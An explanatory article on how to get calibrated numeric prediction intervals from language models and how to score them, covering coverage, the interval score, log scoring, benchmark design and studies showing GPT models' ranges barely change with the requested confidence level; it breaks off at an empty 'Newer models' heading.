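# Getting calibrated numeric ranges from language models and showing them to people

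## What a 90% range promises

A prediction interval is a lower and an upper bound with a stated probability that an unknown number will fall between them. Weather services and economists have published such ranges for decades. People now also ask language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, for ranges on what a project will cost or how long a job will take. Suppose a manager asks a model how long it will take to migrate a firm's customer records to a new database and gets the answer "20 to 30 days, 90% sure", but the migration takes 40 days.

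A 90% range leaves a one in ten chance that the truth lies outside it, so a single miss does not show that the range was bad. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of early research on how well people judge probabilities, makes the same point with probabilities for statements. If a judge gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and it proves false, that does not show the probability was wrong. But if the judge gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 prove true, something is wrong with the judge's probabilities.

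Even ten ranges can give strong evidence that a model's 90% ranges miss too often. Suppose the manager has ten ranges from the same model, each for a separate project, and each has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The chance of exactly *k* misses is then the binomial probability C(10, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10−*k*). The probability of two or more misses is 26%, so two misses are no reason to doubt the ranges. The probability of four or more is 1.3%, and five or more would happen about once in 600 such sets. This assumes that the misses are independent. If all ten projects waited on the same late supplier, ten misses might be little more informative than one.

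The manager also can't fault the model for how far 40 days is past 30, because the answer gave only two bounds and a probability, and the remaining 10% can lie anywhere outside those bounds. On a bell curve centred on 25 days, the bounds would put one standard deviation at about 3 days, and 40 days would be nearly five standard deviations out, with a probability below one in a million. But the answer didn't specify a bell curve, and durations need not follow one. A migration can't take less than zero days, but it can run months late.

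### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

A range's nominal level is the probability attached to it, here 90%. Coverage is the share of a set of ranges that contain the true value. Ranges are calibrated when their coverage equals their nominal level over the long run, so calibrated 90% ranges contain the true value nine times in ten, and calibrated 50% ranges half the time. Ranges that are too narrow for their level are overprecise.

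The bounds are usually quantiles (called "fractiles" in older papers). A quantile is the value below which a given share of a probability distribution lies. If 20 days is the 5% quantile, the migration has a 5% chance of taking less than 20 days. The 5% and 95% quantiles bound a central 90% range, with a 5% chance of a miss on each side. A request for "a 90% range" doesn't specify a central one. If 28 days is the 90% quantile, "0 to 28 days" is also a 90% range, but any miss would be late. A manager who worries only about lateness should know which kind of range they have, because the chance of exceeding the upper bound is 5% for the central range and 10% for the other.

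Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that a person could be extremely well calibrated by always answering with the overall frequency of an event, which gives no information about the case at hand. The discussion under *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, describes a cruder trick for numeric ranges. A person gives nine ranges from zero to infinity and a tenth that is obviously wrong, such as 1 to 2 million for the population of the United Kingdom. Nine of the ten ranges contain the truth, which meets the 90% target. Ranges should therefore also be sharp, meaning narrow. Among calibrated ranges, narrower ones are better, and statisticians have formulas that penalize both width and misses.

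A prediction interval also differs from a confidence interval in the textbook sense. A prediction interval is a range for one outcome, while a confidence interval is a range for a fixed quantity behind many outcomes, such as an average, and can be far narrower. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* (Rinne and Mazzocco, 2013) uses a fictitious town that averages 30 inches of rain a year, with a 95% chance that any given year's total lies between 18 and 42 inches. That range is a prediction interval, which is what a farmer choosing a crop needs. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 inches. If the average came from 36 years of records, its standard error would be 6/√36, or 1 inch, and a 95% confidence interval for the long-run average would run from about 28 to 32 inches. Next year's rain would fall outside that interval roughly three times in four.

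Writers do not use "prediction interval" and "confidence interval" consistently. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken use "prediction interval" for a manager's minimum and maximum effort for a software project at a given level of confidence. In *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) use "confidence interval" for people's ranges around facts they do not know. Papers on language models also often use "confidence interval" for a range around a single unknown number, so a reader has to check what the bounds are meant to contain.

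### Where a model's range comes from

A language model produces numbers the same way it produces words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. Software randomly draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many models first write out some reasoning, such as a list of the migration's stages with a guess for each, and the final number depends on that reasoning, which can differ each time. The same question can therefore get an answer of 25 days once and 35 days the next time.

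So each answer is one draw from a distribution of possible answers. The model also samples the "20" and the "30" in a written range as tokens, and nothing in that procedure forces 5% of its possible single-number answers to fall below 20 and 5% above 30. If the manager asked a hundred times for a single number, the replies might run from 12 days to 60, or they might all be 25, and the model could write a range of 20 to 30 in either case.

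Token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is, not how likely it is to be true. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though each word can have a high probability given the words before it. Similarly, the duration "30 days" may get a high probability simply because people like to write round numbers.

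Much of the early work on models' confidence used a simpler format than a range, in which the model gives an answer and a single probability that the answer is right. This suits questions where an answer can be exactly right, such as multiple-choice questions, but it works poorly for a duration, because the chance that the migration takes exactly 25 days is small however much the model knows. Lichtenstein and colleagues note that a question about an uncertain number can always be turned into one or more yes-or-no questions, such as whether the migration will take more than 30 days. The probabilities for enough of these thresholds would trace out the full distribution, and a range gives two points on it.

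Xiong and colleagues tested single confidence scores from five models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, on eight sets of questions ranging from school arithmetic to professional law. The stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of 5. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 52 percentage points for GPT-3 and 18 for GPT-4. The scores were also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer from GPT-4 were compared, the right one had the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

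One of their results shows that good calibration doesn't guarantee usefulness here either. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through a set of school mathematics problems, it got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. The gap was only about six points, but because the scores were all the same, they were useless for deciding which answers to check. Agreement among repeated answers was more informative. On the same problems, comparing five answers from GPT-3.5 raised the score for distinguishing right and wrong answers from 55% to 93%. Newer models have long since replaced these, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

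### How people do at the same task

Xiong and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. If so, that is not encouraging, because people's own ranges have been poorly calibrated in experiments. The standard experiment is in Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, first circulated as a draft in 1969. Their subjects were mostly Harvard Business School students who knew the basics of decision analysis. They wrote down five values for each of ten unknown quantities, such as the share of students answering the questionnaire who preferred bourbon to Scotch: the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles and two extremes.

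One subgroup gave the 1% and 99% quantiles as its extremes, which bound a 98% range. Lichtenstein and colleagues, who tabulated the results, report that 46% of the true values fell outside that range, when only 2% should have. A second subgroup gave the 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles, and 40% of the true values fell outside, when only 0.2% should have. Asking for the "minimum possible" and "maximum possible" values left 47% outside, and asking for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values left 38% outside.

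Alpert and Raiffa then asked three more groups ten questions, gave them a long report on how they had done, urged them to set their extreme values further apart, and asked them ten new questions. The share of answers outside the 98% range fell from 39% to 23% in two of the groups taken together and from 21% to 9% in the third, but the ranges were still much too narrow.

Lack of knowledge only partly explains why people's ranges miss too often. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1973 experiment in which Brown gave 31 people extensive historical data with each of 14 questions. For example, when asked to predict the US consumer price index for December 1970, they saw its value for every quarter since March 1962. Their 98% ranges still missed 42% of the time. On 11 of the questions, the range from the lowest to the highest historical value contained the correct answer.

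Some weather forecasters did far better. Murphy and Winkler asked forecasters for central 75% ranges for the next day's high temperature. In two experiments, 27% and 21% of the temperatures fell outside the ranges, against an ideal of 25%. These forecasters made predictions daily and soon learned the outcomes, but Lichtenstein and colleagues could not tell whether practice, instructions or the nature of the quantity explained their better results. In another study, by Staël von Holstein, forecasters gave ranges that were much too narrow.

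*The case for overconfidence is overstated* reports a similar shortfall in people's 90% ranges, which usually contain the truth only 40% to 60% of the time.

The way people are asked for a range affects how often it contains the truth a good deal. In 2004 Soll and Klayman compared two ways of asking for an 80% range. Some questions asked for the range directly. Others asked separately for a value that the truth had a 90% chance of exceeding and a value that it had a 90% chance of falling below, which is mathematically equivalent. The direct ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and the two-part ranges 57%. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) reports that Soll and Klayman attribute the difference to people drawing on more evidence when they have to produce two separate estimates.

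The gap shrinks further when people do not have to set the bounds themselves. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that overconfidence almost vanished when people judged the probability that a given range contained the truth. An older experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, with seven to nine students in each group, found a similar effect. When students named quantiles for 20 quantities, 34% of the true values fell outside their 98% ranges. The figure was 5% for students who instead gave probabilities for fixed values, such as the chance that Canada had more than 25 million people. But Murphy and Winkler's forecasters were better calibrated when they set the bounds themselves, though only nine forecasters took part in that comparison.

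Perhaps people do not believe their own ranges. In five experiments by Teigen and Jørgensen, people gave ranges for general-knowledge items, such as the population of Spain, and then said how likely those ranges were to be right. For ranges that were supposed to be 90% certain, their confidence could be 50% or less, and the share that contained the truth was lower still. The essay co-written by Mandelkern describes a similar result, in which people who had given ten 90% ranges expected, on average, six of them to be right.

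Teigen and Jørgensen also found that the width of a range hardly changed with the level of confidence they asked for. That would explain why people look worst calibrated at high levels. Someone who gives much the same range at every level will be overprecise at 90% and may be about right, or even too cautious, at lower levels. Teigen and Jørgensen did find less overconfidence in 50% ranges than in 90% ranges. The discussion under *The case for overconfidence is overstated* also includes a second-hand report of unpublished studies in which 20% ranges were too wide.

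Researchers disagree about why people's ranges are too narrow. One explanation, which Lichtenstein and colleagues take from Tversky and Kahneman, is anchoring, in which people start from a best guess and do not move far enough away from it. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* offers a more charitable explanation. In ordinary conversation, a range has to be informative as well as true. A guest who promises to arrive "between 5 and 8" is accurate but doesn't help the cook. On this view, people asked for a range narrow it to be informative. They don't do the same when asked for a probability, because "95%" is no more informative an answer than "50%".

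The second account fits the effects of question format and people's low confidence in their own ranges well, but it fits the evidence on rewards less well. If people could give wider ranges but preferred to be informative, rewarding them for accuracy should help. In 1974, Pickhardt and Wallace tried course credit and, separately, feedback from a scoring rule. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that neither changed the number of misses. Defenders of this account can reply that a small incentive won't break a lifelong habit. That is plausible, but it also makes the habit harder to distinguish from overconfidence.

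## How to score a set of ranges

The simplest test of a model's ranges is to count how often they contain the truth. Suppose there are *N* questions, and question *i* has the range *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ and the true value *y*ᵢ. Then

coverage = (number of questions with *l*ᵢ ≤ *y*ᵢ ≤ *u*ᵢ) / *N*.

Measured coverage depends partly on luck. If each range has probability *p* of containing the truth and the *N* questions are independent, the standard error of the coverage is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). At a true coverage of 90%, that is 3 percentage points with 100 questions and about 1 point with 1,000. A calibrated model will usually score between 84% and 96% on 100 questions, so a score of 86% is weak evidence of miscalibration. On 1,000 questions, 86% would be more than four standard errors below 90%.

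Very high confidence levels need more questions to test, because misses are rare. Suppose a model's "99%" ranges contain the truth only 97% of the time, so it misses three times as often as it should. On 100 questions, it would still have a 42% chance of missing at most twice, which would look fine.

### What coverage leaves out

Coverage doesn't measure width, so nine infinite ranges and one absurd range that misses achieve 90% coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a formal version of this trick, which for 90% coverage returns the whole number line with probability 0.9 and an empty range otherwise.

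A model's ranges can also have the right coverage overall but fail for a whole group, even when no one is trying to cheat. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's 95% ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25, as long as they are right more than 95% of the time for everyone else.

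The same thing can happen with the database migrations. Suppose half of a firm's migrations are simple and half are complex. In each group, durations follow a bell curve around the model's best guess, with a standard deviation of 2 days for the simple migrations and 10 days for the complex ones. A model that always answers "best guess plus or minus 12.8 days" has 90% coverage overall. But it covers nearly all the simple migrations and only 80% of the complex ones, and its ranges for the simple ones are about four times as wide as they need to be.

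### The interval score

The interval score, also called the Winkler score, combines width and misses in one number. For a range from *l* to *u* with nominal level 1 − α, it is

score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth lies outside the range).

Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each day of width adds 1 to the score and each day by which the range misses adds 20. For a 50% range, each day by which it misses adds only 4, because such a range should miss half the time.

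The migration took 40 days. The range of 20 to 30 days is 10 days wide and misses by 10 days, so it scores 10 + 20 × 10 = 210. The table compares this range with two wider ones and shows what each would have scored if the migration had taken 28 days.

| 90% range | Score if it takes 40 days | Score if it takes 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 days | 210 | 10 |
| 15 to 50 days | 35 | 35 |
| 5 to 200 days | 195 | 195 |

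The range of 5 to 200 days contains the true value but is so wide that it scores almost as badly as the narrow range that missed. One score, like one miss, proves little, because the narrow range would have scored best of the three if the migration had taken 28 days.

On average, the best strategy is to give the true quantiles. Call the unknown duration *Y*. The expected score is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × E[max(*l* − *Y*, 0)] + (2/α) × E[max(*Y* − *u*, 0)].

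Now raise the upper bound by a small amount *h*. The width grows by *h*. The penalty falls by (2/α)*h* whenever *Y* is above *u*, which happens with probability P(*Y* > *u*). So the expected score changes by

*h* × [1 − (2/α) × P(*Y* > *u*)].

This is negative as long as P(*Y* > *u*) is more than α/2, and positive once it is less. The expected score is therefore lowest when the chance of exceeding the upper bound is α/2, which makes *u* the 1 − α/2 quantile. The same argument makes *l* the α/2 quantile. If there is an 8% chance that the migration takes more than 30 days, moving the upper bound from 30 to 31 adds 1 to the score for the extra width and reduces the penalty by about 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 on average, so it's worth doing. If the chance were 5%, the two changes would cancel out.

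Statisticians call a score *proper* if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they actually believe. Infinite ranges no longer help, because their score is infinite, but a single one makes the whole average infinite. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) therefore averages over the finite ranges and reports the share of infinite ones separately. Readers need both numbers, because a model could otherwise avoid its worst scores by giving infinite ranges on the hardest questions. For the same reason, they need to know the share of questions that a language model refuses to answer.

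The interval score also distinguishes the model that gives every migration the same margin from one that gives each kind of migration its own correct 90% range. Both have 90% coverage, but the first has an average score of about 35 and the second about 25 (lower is better).

Coverage and the interval score can rank two forecasters differently. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) compares two statistical models, SARIMA and KCDE, that predicted flu activity one week ahead in the 2016/17 season. SARIMA's 80% ranges contained 88% of the outcomes, and KCDE's contained all of them. SARIMA's coverage was closer to the nominal 80%, but KCDE had the better interval score because its ranges contained more of the outcomes and were about as wide on average.

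The argument about quantiles holds only for central ranges. A forecaster who is asked for "a 90% range" might reasonably give the shortest one instead, which for a skewed quantity such as a project's duration usually sits lower than the central one. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) reports that shortest ranges are not "elicitable", meaning that no score is always best for a forecaster who honestly gives the shortest range. A test should therefore ask explicitly for the 5% and 95% quantiles.

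### Quantities of very different sizes

The interval score is in the units of the question, so questions with large numbers can dominate an average. Suppose the manager also asked what the migration would cost, got a range of $40,000 to $60,000, and paid $70,000. That range scores 20,000 + 20 × 10,000 = 220,000. Averaged with the 210 for the duration, the cost question makes up more than 99.9% of the total, although the two ranges were about equally bad. Using the same units throughout doesn't solve this, because in a set of software projects, a few that cost millions would still dominate the average.

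The usual remedy is to take logarithms of both bounds and the true value, and then apply the same formula. With natural logarithms, the range of 20 to 30 days scores

ln(30/20) + 20 × ln(40/30) ≈ 0.41 + 5.75 ≈ 6.2.

The range of 15 to 50 days scores about 1.2, and the range of 5 to 200 days scores about 3.7. The cost range scores about 3.5, so its score is now on a similar scale to those of the durations. These scores depend only on ratios, so measuring the migration in hours instead of days doesn't change them. The score remains proper because the logarithm of a 95% quantile is the 95% quantile of the logarithm.

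*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a set of 1,000 forecasting questions for language models, uses this version and calls its average the mean log interval score. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same score. Its questions ask for rough magnitudes, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the answers are powers of ten. Scoring the exponents gives a log score in base 10, and multiplying it by about 2.3 converts it to natural logarithms.

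Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, warn against taking logarithms of the scores instead of the bounds and outcomes. The resulting score is no longer proper, and in their simulation overconfident models scored best. Dividing each score by the true value is also a mistake, because a miss then counts for less when the outcome is large, so forecasters gain by setting their bounds too low. Dividing the bounds and the outcome by a number known in advance, such as last year's figure, is safe.

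Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. A lower bound of zero, as in "0 to 28 days", would give an infinite width, and the method can't score forecasts of quantities that might be negative, such as profit or a change in employment. Qin and Andriushchenko do not say how they treat such cases. A common fix is to add a small constant *a* to every number before taking logarithms. Bosse and colleagues find that this makes little difference to values more than five times *a*, but that the choice of *a* can change which forecaster ranks first. Adding *a* also doesn't help with numbers below −*a*. For quantities that can be negative, it is simpler to divide the ordinary score by a fixed scale chosen beforehand.

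The two groups of epidemic forecasters disagree about whether large quantities should count for more. Bracher and colleagues argue that predicting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse error than predicting 2 when 4 occur, and that the score should reflect this. Bosse and colleagues answer that ordinary scores give little weight to missing the start of an outbreak, when the numbers are still small. They rescored forecasts by seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The models' rankings on any single forecast mostly stayed the same, but their rankings by average score changed considerably. The Hub's own combined forecast still ranked first. A firm that cares about its total budget has good reason to score in dollars. The log version seems the better default for a general test of whether a model's ranges reflect how accurate its estimates are.

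Neither version fully prevents one terrible answer from dominating an average. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) gives the example of a forecaster whose 90% range is 1 billion to 1.000000001 billion when the truth is 10. The ordinary score is about 20 billion. The log score is about 368, which would still add 3.7 to the average over 100 questions. Greenberg wants to limit the points for a single answer so that people practising their calibration don't get discouraged. But a cap can make a score improper. Suppose scores were capped at 50 and a forecaster thought every duration from 0 to 300 days equally likely. An honest 90% range would be 270 days wide and always score 50, so the forecaster would do best with a range about 24 days wide, which would contain the truth only 8% of the time. For testing a model, it is safer to leave the score uncapped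 and report the median alongside the mean.

### Scoring a whole distribution

A range gives two quantiles, and the pinball loss can score each one separately. For a quantile *q* at level τ, the loss is τ × (*y* − *q*) when the true value *y* is above *q*, and (1 − τ) × (*q* − *y*) when it is below. For a 95% quantile measured in days, the loss is 0.95 for each day the true value is above the quantile and 0.05 for each day it is below.

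The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses for the two bounds, multiplied by 2/α, as Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) show in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*. In the migration example, the lower bound of 20 days has a loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1 and the upper bound of 30 days has a loss of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Their sum is 10.5, and multiplying it by 20 again gives 210. Some authors, including Bracher and colleagues, define the pinball loss as twice this amount, so comparing numbers requires checking which definition was used. A manager who cares only about lateness can ask for the 95% quantile alone and score it with its pinball loss.

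Some methods produce a full probability distribution, and the usual score for those is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of *x* or less. Then

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*x*) − 1(*x* ≥ *y*)]² d*x*,

where 1(*x* ≥ *y*) is 0 below the true value and 1 from the true value upwards. That step is what *F* would look like if the forecaster had known the answer, so the CRPS measures how far the forecast was from perfect knowledge. It also equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels from 0 to 1.

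When a forecast is a single number, the CRPS is its absolute error. If the migration takes 40 days, an estimate of exactly 25 days scores 15. A distribution spread evenly between 20 and 30 days scores 13.3, and one spread evenly between 15 and 50 days scores 4.5.

The weighted interval score is a weighted average of the error of a forecaster's median and the interval scores of several ranges, such as 50%, 80% and 90%. It approximates the CRPS. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes free software that computes the score and splits it into parts for width, predicting too high and predicting too low.

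The CRPS penalizes distant misses much less than the interval score does. Once the truth lies beyond the whole distribution, each further day adds 1 to the CRPS but 20 to the interval score of a 90% range. Bracher and colleagues found two flu models that put too little probability on extreme outcomes and still did comparatively well on the CRPS, because their central estimates were good. So a good CRPS doesn't show that a model's 90% ranges can be trusted.

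### What a fair test needs

A model trained on the answers can give very narrow ranges that are always right. One way to prevent this is to ask about events after the model's training data ends. Qin and Andriushchenko used only models whose documented training data ended before September 2025. They generated questions from news articles, and the questions had resolution dates between September 2025 and January 2026. Such a test goes out of date once newer models are trained on news from those months.

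Dates alone don't guarantee that an answer is new. One sample question in *QuantSightBench* is how much developed nations have agreed to provide annually in climate finance by 2035. Governments agreed on that figure, $300 billion, at the Baku climate summit in November 2024, so a model could reproduce it from its training data.

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) draws its questions from large public datasets instead of the news. It applies randomly chosen filters and computes statistics that probably nobody has published, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. Models are therefore unlikely to have memorized the answers, but the questions test estimates of existing facts, so the results may not carry over to forecasts.

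Testers should also check units. The recorded answer to the climate question is 300, in billions of dollars, so a model that answered in dollars would be off by a factor of a billion. *QuantSightBench* prompts models to match the units in the question's resolution criteria. Renda and colleagues excluded one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, because it misread units. Even confusing dollars with thousands of dollars adds about 138 to the log interval score of a 90% range, whereas a decent range scores 1 or 2. Testers should count unit errors separately, because asking for wider ranges won't fix them.

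Results should also be split by topic and by size, since good coverage on one kind of question can hide bad coverage on another. Each group needs enough questions to give a reliable estimate of coverage. *QuantSightBench* has 258 questions on business, finance and technology but only 55 on education, where the standard error at 90% coverage is 4 percentage points.

Qin and Andriushchenko group questions by the size of the true value, which can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated because nobody knows that value when the model answers. Suppose a model gives a perfectly calibrated range of 15 to 50 days for every migration. Its coverage is still zero among the migrations that took more than 50 days. The distortion is smaller when each group spans a factor of ten, as most of theirs do, but grouping by the model's own median estimate avoids it.

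Misses above and below the range need separate counts, because coverage alone doesn't show whether they are balanced. Allen and colleagues require a calibrated central range to miss equally often on both sides, so 1,000 ranges at 90% should produce about 50 misses above and 50 below, give or take 14. If the ranges predicted project finish dates and all 100 misses were late projects, coverage would still be exactly 90%.

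An average score means little without something to compare it with. A simple baseline gives every question of the same kind the same range, from the 5% quantile of past outcomes to the 95% quantile. If a model doesn't score better than this baseline, its ranges are no more useful than the past outcomes alone. A tester who has used some outcomes to adjust the model's ranges must make the comparison on other questions, so Epstein and colleagues set aside 500 of their 1,000 questions for testing.

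## Asking for a range in words

The easiest way to get a range from a language model is to ask for one. A range that the model writes in its reply is a stated range. Asking works with any model because it needs only the text of the answer. But the range depends on the wording of the question and on how well the model can turn its uncertainty into numbers.

### Fixing the question

"How long will the migration take?" has several right answers. The count could start when the manager signs the contract or when the engineers begin work. It could end when they copy the last record or when staff stop using the old database. The unit matters too, because 30 working days is 42 calendar days. The prompt should specify the quantity, the unit, the start and end points, and what counts as part of the job. Otherwise nobody can check afterwards whether the range contained the true value.

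A model may answer a related question instead of the one asked, even when the prompt is clear. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite estimate how strongly each feature in a dataset affects an outcome when the other features stay fixed. The estimates mostly followed how the outcome varies with each feature without holding the others fixed, and changing the prompt did not correct this. For example, a model asked how much a third bathroom adds to the price of a given house might instead give the price difference between houses with two bathrooms and houses with three, which also tend to be larger.

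Labels affect a model's estimates more than explanations do. When Zou and Liu kept the feature names but shuffled the one-line descriptions, Gemini's estimates hardly changed on 17 of 28 problems. Naming a quantity "duration without testing" may therefore work better than naming it "duration" and adding a note that it excludes testing.

### Choosing a format

The prompt also has to include a probability level, because a "likely range" can't be tested for calibration. The shortest format has two bounds. Defining each bound by its own probability is safer than requesting "a 90% range", which may leave unequal probabilities above and below it.

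Asking for several quantiles takes one more line and also yields a best estimate and a 50% range. A prompt for the migration might read:

> Estimate how many working days it will take to move our 40,000 customer records to the new database. Count from 11 January 2027, when work starts, to the first day staff use only the new database. Include testing and supplier delays. Estimate the time for this project, not the average project of its kind. First list what could make the move faster or slower. Then give five numbers of working days, smallest first, so that the chances of finishing in less time than each are 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% respectively.

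A model can instead give a mean and a standard deviation, but these don't determine a range until someone chooses the shape of the distribution. With a mean of 30 days and a standard deviation of 20, a bell curve gives a central 90% range from −3 to 63 days. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, gives 9 to 68 days. The lognormal suits durations and costs better, because it can't go below zero and has a long upper tail.

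The model can also name the distribution and its parameters. Statisticians often want this because they can use the result as a prior, a distribution that expresses what someone believes about a number before seeing the data, and then update it. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) describes a long prompt that also told models to check and reflect on their choices. The models' moderately informative priors were still often too narrow, which made them overconfident, and sometimes too wide.

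Another format is to divide all possible values into intervals, such as "under 10 days" and "10 to 20 days", and ask for the probability of each. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that Haran, Moore and Morewedge found in 2010 that this makes people less overprecise.

### Common errors

The prompts in Renda and colleagues' OpenEstimate benchmark include warnings about three kinds of error. One is answering in the wrong unit. If a question is in millions of dollars and the model estimates that a company has raised $3.5 million, it should write 3.5, not 3,500,000.

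Models can also make errors with the lognormal distribution, whose parameters are on a logarithmic scale. To express a median of 30 dollars, a model should set the parameter μ to ln 30, or about 3.4. If it writes 30 instead, the median becomes e³⁰, about ten trillion dollars. Renda and colleagues had models convert μ back into ordinary units as a check. Asking for quantiles avoids the problem because the model doesn't have to write numbers on the log scale.

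Models may also confuse the spread among individuals with uncertainty about an average. Renda and colleagues wanted ranges for averages, such as the mean weight of a group of patients, so they told models not to describe how much individual patients differ. The manager instead needs a range for the next migration, and a range for the average of many similar migrations would be far too narrow.

Simple code can catch the worst of these errors by checking that the quantiles are in increasing order, that a duration is positive, and that the median is within a factor of about ten of a figure known beforehand.

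### Whether models follow the requested level

A model that uses the requested confidence level correctly should give wider ranges at 95% than at 60%. Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. They set the level in the prompt at 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95%, asked for a lower and an upper bound, and explained that the bounds should be further apart when the model is less sure.

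Every question had a numeric answer. Of the questions, 3,262 were about company finances and came from the FinQA dataset, 2,058 came from two sets of medical exam questions, and 1,606 came from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Bahaj and colleagues ran each combination of question, level and prompt five times, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows the percentage of ranges that contained the right answer.

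| Questions | Model | Asked for 60% | Asked for 95% | 60%, with reasoning | 95%, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| FinQA | GPT-4o mini | 17 | 21 | 20 | 22 |
| Medical | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49 | 48 | 49 | 48 |
| Medical | GPT-4o mini | 60 | 60 | 67 | 68 |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60 | 59 | 59 | 58 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o mini | 69 | 67 | 81 | 80 |

With reasoning, GPT-4o mini's ranges on MMLU contained the answer about 80% of the time, whatever confidence level the prompt requested. Its 95% ranges were therefore too narrow, its 60% ranges too wide, and its 80% ranges right by coincidence. Teigen and Jørgensen similarly found that people's ranges hardly changed with the requested level.

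Bahaj and colleagues also report that level and width were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.01). This is weaker evidence than the flat coverage because they used raw widths. The answers in MMLU alone run as high as 9.8 trillion, so a few enormous ranges would hide the effect of the level even if a model widened every range correctly.

Two problems with the prompt also call for caution. As printed, it defines the lower bound as a number with only a (100 − *c*/2)% chance that the answer is below it, where *c* is the level. For a 90% range that gives 55%, when it should be 5%. This may be a misprint in the paper, but if the models received that text, their instructions were contradictory. The prompt template also has no place for the company reports that FinQA questions refer to. If the models never saw those reports, that would explain their poor estimates, although a model without the relevant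 data should have given very wide ranges.

Relative to the size of the bounds, ranges were widest on FinQA, where the models missed most often, and narrowest on MMLU, where they missed least. The widths seem to have partly tracked how hard the questions were, even though the models didn't adjust them to the confidence level.

Numbers in the prompt also changed the ranges. Bahaj and colleagues added hints such as "the textbook shows that answer is", followed by a random range around the right answer. GPT-4o mini's coverage on FinQA rose from 18% to between 45% and 50%. The hints revealed information about the answer, so the gain doesn't show better calibration. But it suggests that a manager who writes "we think about 25 days" may get back a range built around that guess.

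### Merging and revising ranges

Combining several ranges may give a better one when a single range is too narrow. Bahaj and colleagues took three of GPT-4o mini's ranges for the same question and level and merged them in different ways. They also showed the model three ranges as answers from "a group of people" and told it to choose the most likely one and to propose one of its own. The table gives coverage in per cent, averaged over the five levels.

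| Method | FinQA | Medical | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range, unchanged | 18 | 60 | 68 |
| Average of the bounds | 19 | 57 | 65 |
| Average, longer ranges count more | 19 | 56 | 58 |
| Average, shorter ranges count more | 17 | 51 | 47 |
| Lowest lower bound to highest upper bound | 34 | 71 | 76 |
| Range the model chose | 18 | 61 | 68 |
| Range the model proposed | 15 | 51 | 59 |

Averaging did little for FinQA and made the other two worse. A single reply in the wrong unit can cause this. Suppose two replies about the migration are 20 to 30 and 22 to 32 days, and a third is 480 to 720 because the model answered in hours. The average range is 174 to 261 days, which misses a true value of 28 even though two of the three replies contained it. Taking the median of the lower bounds and the median of the upper bounds would give 22 to 32 days, but Bahaj and colleagues did not test medians.

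A range from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound contains each of the originals, so its coverage can't be lower than theirs. With nine ranges from mixed levels, coverage reached 55%, 82% and 85% on the three sets. But the combined range has no nominal level, and it keeps widening as the model gives more replies. Bahaj and colleagues don't report an interval score for it, so the gain in coverage may not have justified the extra width.

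When the model revised its first answer, choosing among three ranges made almost no difference, and proposing a new range reduced coverage by 3 to 9 percentage points. This surprised Bahaj and colleagues, because people do better when they can see other people's answers. Asking a model to "double-check" a range that is too narrow is therefore not a reliable way to correct it.

### Newer models

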